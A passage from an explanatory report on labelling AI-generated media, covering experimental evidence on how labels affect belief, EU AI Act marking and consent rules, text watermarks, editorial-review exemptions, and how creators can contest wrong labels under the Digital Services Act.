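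On a scale from 0 to 1, a process label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091. Seeing labels on some images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019. On these figures, labelling would increase total belief in AI fakes only if a platform labelled fewer than about one in six of them. Instagram was below that level in Indicator's audit of March 2026 but well above it in the September test. This is a rough estimate, because the effect on unlabelled images might be smaller when labels are rare.

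The harm is probably smaller than the average suggests, because the increase was clearest for genuine photographs, where it is welcome, and was not statistically significant for unlabelled AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect, because labels also made people more sceptical in general, which offset this tendency.

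More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants became more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. The reposted flood photograph is this kind of content.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake. Clark and Lewandowsky measured part of it. In their second experiment, 89.7% of participants found an official guilty because of a real video when they saw no warning, compared with 65.8% when a warning falsely said the video was fake. In their third experiment, the false warning had a smaller effect on ratings of guilt, and that effect could have been due to chance.

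The general reminder significantly lowered people's ratings of the official's guilt, even though it did not make them more likely to say that the real bribe video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes.

None of these experiments tested whether politicians escape blame more often because platforms use AI labels, so this is still debated. The risk seems most serious when a platform bases its label on a forged watermark.

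This literature also argues for habituation, the tendency to stop paying attention to something familiar, without testing it. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (*In Transparency We Trust?*, 2024) warned that labels could overload people with information. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect with repetition, but their own participants saw only one label, once. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that if labels work mainly because people dislike AI, their protection could fade as AI content becomes normal, but so could the unfair suspicion. Testing these effects would require following the same people for months.

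### Process or truth

Many of these problems arise because "AI-generated" describes how content was made, while readers often want to know whether a claim is true or whether someone is trying to deceive them. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that the label reduces a complicated creative process to two categories and provides no information about truth. They also argue that it stigmatises legitimate uses of AI and encourages misplaced trust in unlabelled content. The experiments broadly support both of these side effects, although the second is small and did not appear in every study.

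Their objection is stronger against labels as a remedy for disinformation than against labels altogether, because people can have good reasons to care about origin even when nothing is false. Someone whose face appears in an AI-generated advertisement can object that she never agreed to it, even if the advertisement is accurate. A reader moved by a letter of condolence may care whether the sender wrote it. Journalists have long separated evidence from illustration for a similar reason, and the American Society of Professional Journalists tells them to label re-enactments clearly.

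After using the labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of participants wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% were against them. This is good evidence that readers want labels, but not that they understand them, since many of the same participants had used the labels to judge whether content was true. Participants were also suspicious of the labels. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without one.

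Labeling the origin of content is worthwhile in itself, but a platform that wants to counter a false claim needs to say that the claim is false.

### Which words for which purpose

| Purpose | Wording the evidence favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a picture was made | "AI-generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues' participants found it 0.65 standard deviations more helpful for this than "Misleading" |
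| Reduce belief in a misleading picture | A mention of AI plus a warning that the picture could mislead | It reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations in the same study |
| Discourage sharing | "Manipulated", or "False" after a fact-check | Both reduced people's stated willingness to share; "AI-Generated" did not |
| Correct a false headline | "False" | It had more than three times the effect of an AI label in Altay and Gilardi's study |
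| Avoid suspicion of minor AI use | A short explanation of what AI did | The loss of belief disappeared when Altay and Gilardi's participants read that AI had only polished the text or drafted it |

The second row is less certain than the others. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels in Germany, though the small print under their "Misleading" label also mentioned AI. The evidence on sharing is based on what people said they would do, not what they did.

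Based on these results, the EU's icon should convey the origin of content well but do much less to stop a fake from spreading. Its separate "AI modified" version sensibly addresses readers' assumption that labeled content was made entirely by AI.

The stronger wordings also take longer to apply. Software can add "AI-generated" as soon as it finds a mark, but "False" requires someone to investigate the claim. X could have labeled the Merz picture "AI-generated" within seconds of the upload, but could have labeled it "False" only after Lead Stories' check.

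## Human authorship, choice and correction

"AI-generated" is a poor description of an article that a journalist researched, an AI system translated and an editor corrected. The journalist may want credit, while some readers would rather avoid anything made with AI. A person pictured alongside the article may never have agreed to appear there.

### Where editing ends

Article 50(2) of the AI Act doesn't require a mark where an AI system only assists with standard editing, or where it doesn't substantially alter the material a person supplied or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing in its guidelines as preparing existing content for publication. An edit is no longer standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent.

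| Material | Exempt | Needs a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, minor polishing, translating | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| People in pictures | Removing red-eye, blurring a face | Replacing a person or a face |
| Colour | Minor correction, adding colour to a black-and-white picture | Changing a person's skin colour |
| Sound | Reducing noise | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

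The same technique may require a mark in one case but not in another. Someone with a disability may speak through a customised synthetic voice without a mark, because the software only conveys what they meant to say. A provider whose system imitates somebody else's voice must mark the result. Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile, since software that adds colour to an old portrait has to choose a skin tone.

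Removing an object requires a mark only if it changes the picture's meaning and substance. Removing a tree from behind a minister's head would probably be exempt, but removing a protester's placard from the same spot would not. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, which a person can make for one picture. A program that edits millions of pictures can't reliably make that assessment, so its developer needs a simpler rule, such as recording every use of the generative tool.

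Claude's watermark depends on how many words the model chose, not on whether the meaning changed, so it covers translations even though the Commission exempts them. Conversely, if an editor uses Claude to change "acquitted" to "convicted" in a court report, the edit reverses the meaning, but a detector can't find a watermark in one word.

CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that the exemption doesn't forbid providers from marking such text. It also considers it reasonable, at this scale, not to separate text Claude wrote from text Claude contributed to. This spares the provider from judging every request, but leaves writers to explain the mark. Anthropic states that the watermark doesn't change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it, but that may not reassure a translator whose client has asked for work without AI.

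### Describing the process

Germani and Spitale would replace the yes-or-no label on individual works with a short statement of how people used AI, what they checked and who takes responsibility. They base authorship on intention and accountability, so that an author is someone who decides what a work is for, chooses what goes into it and can defend its claims, regardless of who or what supplied the wording.

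One of their examples is a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines. Editors then choose, rewrite and check the material. Readers could not tell from a single label on the published article which of these steps it referred to. In another example, an artist makes a first version with an image generator, then paints over it by hand. If the watermark survives, a detector attributes the picture to AI without accounting for the painting. If it doesn't, the detector gives no sign that AI was used.

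They also discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. He later revealed that he had combined passages from ChatGPT and Claude with his own writing, and said that nobody could clearly separate the AI text from his.

Germani and Spitale overstate one technical point when they say watermarks tend to work in an all-or-nothing way, because the evidence of a watermark in a text grows gradually. But they are right that a watermark can't measure how much of a work came from AI.

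They anticipate the objection that the public wants to know when someone has used AI. They answer that people mainly want to know how it was used, for example whether a quotation is real and whether an expert checked the claims. Some evidence supports this. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's study were no longer suspicious of headlines when they learned that AI had only polished or drafted the text. The European Commission also tested designs for its icon in several member states, and those with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and understand.

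Process disclosure requires readers to take the author's word. A website that checks nothing can still write "our editors reviewed all content". Signed metadata could confirm that a program removed an object from a picture, but not that anyone telephoned a source. Honest statements can also be vague. Germani and Spitale disclose that they used AI to draft and revise their own paper, but they don't say in that statement which arguments the AI system suggested.

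They accept that such statements can't cover billions of items, and would keep watermarks for bots and other fully automated output. This leaves many cases in between, such as a person who types one sentence and posts whatever comes back. That person had an intention and can take responsibility, but many readers would still call the result AI-generated. It would be sensible to keep the mark on all of this content and add a description of the person's work when there is enough to describe. The EU Code permits this but doesn't require it. Its planned task force will explore an icon that readers can click to see what AI changed.

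### When an editor's review replaces the label

Article 50(4) lifts the duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In Bovens's terms, the exemption gives readers less transparency about how the text was produced in return for accountability, because whoever holds that responsibility must answer for the text.

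Paragraphs 133 to 138 of the European Commission's guidelines require people with relevant knowledge to review the substance of the text deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires an editor who has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and who uses it in practice. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval isn't enough, and neither is a written policy on its own. The exemption lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

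The person or company with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and the public should be able to find their identity and contact details. The Commission accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place to give these details, but paragraph 142 rejects terms of use as a place to disclose AI because people often don't read them.

Media organisations that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures, as Munch explains. Under the European Commission's Code, other signatories need a policy that identifies the responsible person and outlines the staff and measures for review, but they don't have to document the review of each text. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* advises companies to keep some record, because an undocumented review is hard to rely on if questioned.

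A company can keep all the required records and still review almost nothing. Suppose a website publishes 400 AI-written articles a day and employs two reviewers, who each work eight hours. Its policy names an editor, describes a fact-checking step and lists both reviewers. The reviewers have 960 minutes between them, or 2.4 minutes per article. Most people would need longer than that just to read an 800-word article. The website would have the right paperwork but wouldn't qualify for the exemption. An inspector could use the staff list to do this calculation.

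A log of approvals would add little evidence of human review, because it shows only that someone clicked a button. Corrected drafts, notes of calls to sources and a record of rejected articles would be better evidence, although a lack of corrections may only mean that a careful reviewer found nothing wrong. A publisher could also plant known errors in a few drafts and count how many its reviewers catch. The Code doesn't require this test, but it would measure the quality of review more directly than records do.

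The two exemptions treat translation differently. The Commission lists human-reviewed AI translations among the texts that need no label, which implies that unreviewed ones on matters of public interest do need one. A newspaper's unreviewed machine translation on such a matter would therefore need a visible label but no hidden mark. After a proper review it would need neither, though it would probably still contain a watermark if Claude produced it. A reader who complained that the newspaper had hidden its use of AI would then have technical evidence, but the law would not have required the newspaper to disclose it.

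### Seeing less AI content

Some readers would rather see fewer AI-generated items than assess each one. Pinterest and TikTok both announced settings for this in late 2025. Pinterest's setting applies to selected categories, such as art and home decoration. Both companies promised to reduce AI content but not to remove it entirely.

A filter can act only on content that the platform has recognised. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 posts a user would otherwise see are AI-generated, and the filter hides every one that the platform labels. If the platform labelled 61% of them, the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found for their test uploads in September, the filter would hide 122 and leave 78, so about 9% of the remaining posts would still be AI-generated. At the 33% rate they found for deepfakes already in circulation, 134 would remain, or about 14%.

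The filter first hides posts by honest creators who keep their metadata and declare their use of AI, while screenshots stay in the feed. Users who switch it on may also trust the remaining posts more than before. If the platform doesn't separate generated pictures from edited ones, the filter would hide the photograph of the minister along with complete fabrications.

A more useful control would let people hide fully generated pictures but keep retouched ones, or make the filter stricter for news than for cartoons. The marks can support the first option, since C2PA's vocabulary distinguishes generated pictures from retouched ones. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to offer such a control, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to explain the main factors that determine what their systems recommend. Users may learn from this explanation whether AI origin affects their feed, even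 if they can't change it.

### A label is not permission

People may object to appearing in AI-generated pictures even when a platform labels the pictures clearly. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, it let users choose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual contacts or everyone. They could withdraw permission later. To get this control, users had to give OpenAI a recording of their face and voice. The settings applied only inside the app and gave users no control over other video generators, which can work from any photograph found online.

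The EU has gone further for intimate content. Jarovsky describes a new ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than double the limits for breaking the marking rules.

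A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of misuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, but the recital sets no numerical threshold, so inspectors will face much the same difficulty as with watermarks.

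Only the person's face, voice or body has to be realistic, so a believable naked picture of a real politician on the Moon would be covered, but a cartoon would not. Brightening an existing intimate photograph is allowed, but exposing more of the body is not. If a system is meant to produce intimate pictures, the provider must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the user claims to have permission would hardly be enough, because it records the user's statement, not the depicted person's. An identity check would be stronger evidence, but it would also create a very sensitive record.

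*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, links the ban to formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into sexualised AI images, such as those made with X's Grok.

A label has no effect on whether such a picture is lawful. In paragraph 96 of its guidelines, the European Commission tells platforms to judge reported content only by the rules on illegal content, ignoring any mark or label. Companies that sign the Code also acknowledge that labelling doesn't replace the consent that other laws require. Both positions are sensible, because many people in the experiments on deepfake warnings judged someone by a video they knew to be fake.

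Only deployers can break the part of the ban that concerns use, and the AI Act doesn't count people acting privately as deployers. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home would therefore seem to be outside the ban, though criminal law or the neighbour's right to her own image may apply. The picture of Merz with Epstein isn't intimate, so Merz would also have to rely on other law, such as personality rights.

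### Refusing AI training

Creators may also want to keep their work out of AI training data. In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to do so. For work published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

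A rightsholder's refusal to allow mining doesn't bind everyone. The Directive lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out of that. Other countries have their own copyright rules, so the same refusal may not be legally binding there.

The technical ways to refuse AI training are weaker than the law. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. The file doesn't block a crawler that ignores it, and it doesn't cover copies of a photograph on other websites. A photographer can instead put a "do not train" entry in the picture's signed metadata, which travels with the file. But a platform that strips the metadata removes this entry, just as it removes a mark of AI origin. A developer that later finds the stripped copy may see no refusal, though the photographer never withdrew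 it.

Enforcement is harder still, because the photographer has to show that a company used the picture. Providers must publish summaries of their training content, but these rarely identify individual photographs. Refusing permission later also doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

### Contesting a wrong mark or label

The right place to complain depends on who made the mistake.

| Complaint | First step | Useful evidence |
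|---|---|---|
| A platform labels a real photograph as AI-generated | The platform's complaint system | The original file, neighbouring frames, the editing history |
| A detector flags a text that AI only translated or corrected | Whoever acted on the result | The original text, dated drafts, the request to the AI system |
| A publisher omits a required label | The publisher, then a market surveillance authority | The published item and any mark found in it |
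| A fake picture shows someone without permission | The platform's system for reporting illegal content | The post and proof that the person is identifiable |

Suppose a photographer posts a genuine picture of a flood, and a platform labels it "AI-generated" and shows it to fewer people. Under Article 17 of the DSA, the platform must give reasons when it restricts content as illegal or against its terms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the reasons include the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the facts behind the decision. The photographer would benefit most from knowing whether the platform had relied on metadata, a watermark or the picture's appearance.

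The photographer can then use the complaint system that Article 20 requires. It must be free and stay open for at least six months after the decision, and the platform must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. If the complaint fails, the photographer can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform, or to a court.

The route is less certain if the platform labels the picture but doesn't reduce its reach. The DSA lists demotion as a restriction but doesn't mention labels. The photographer could point out that the Commission's own database of moderation decisions includes labelling among visibility restrictions. The platform could reply that it labels all AI content for information and hasn't accused anyone of breaking its terms. Both arguments are reasonable, so a photographer whose picture was demoted has a much stronger case than one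 who lost only credibility.

The quality of these procedures varies. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argued in a complaint against TikTok that generic reasons don't meet Article 17, because users can't tell what to challenge. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A photographer who can't submit the original file has little chance of correcting a technical mistake. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) notes that such failures can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

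Complaints against deployers are less well protected. The European Commission's Code encourages signatories to provide a way to report missing or incorrect labels. Signatories must review well-supported reports, but their duty to correct problems covers breaches of Article 50(4) and (5). A missing label on a deepfake is clearly a breach, but a false label on a human-written article may not be, because those provisions require companies to disclose AI content and don't specifically address human work labelled as AI by mistake.

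A student accused because of a text watermark can't use the DSA against a university and has to rely on the university's own appeal procedure. The student may also be unable to repeat the test, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their text detectors to approved users. A fair procedure would give the student the signed result that the Code requires detectors to offer, and let an independent expert test the same text again. If the watermark is really there, the student should contest the conclusion drawn from it rather than the test result. A student who wrote the essay in Romanian and had Claude translate it, for example, could use dated drafts to explain why Claude chose every word of the English version.

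A market surveillance authority could investigate a detector that regularly flags human work as AI-generated. But the authority supervises products, so it is unlikely to settle whether one student cheated.

Even a successful complaint may correct only one copy of a video. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok writes its AI label into the metadata of downloaded videos. If TikTok wrongly labels a genuine video and later removes the label, copies downloaded in the meantime still carry the error in their signed metadata. Another platform could read that metadata and label the video again, and the person who filmed it would have to complain again there.
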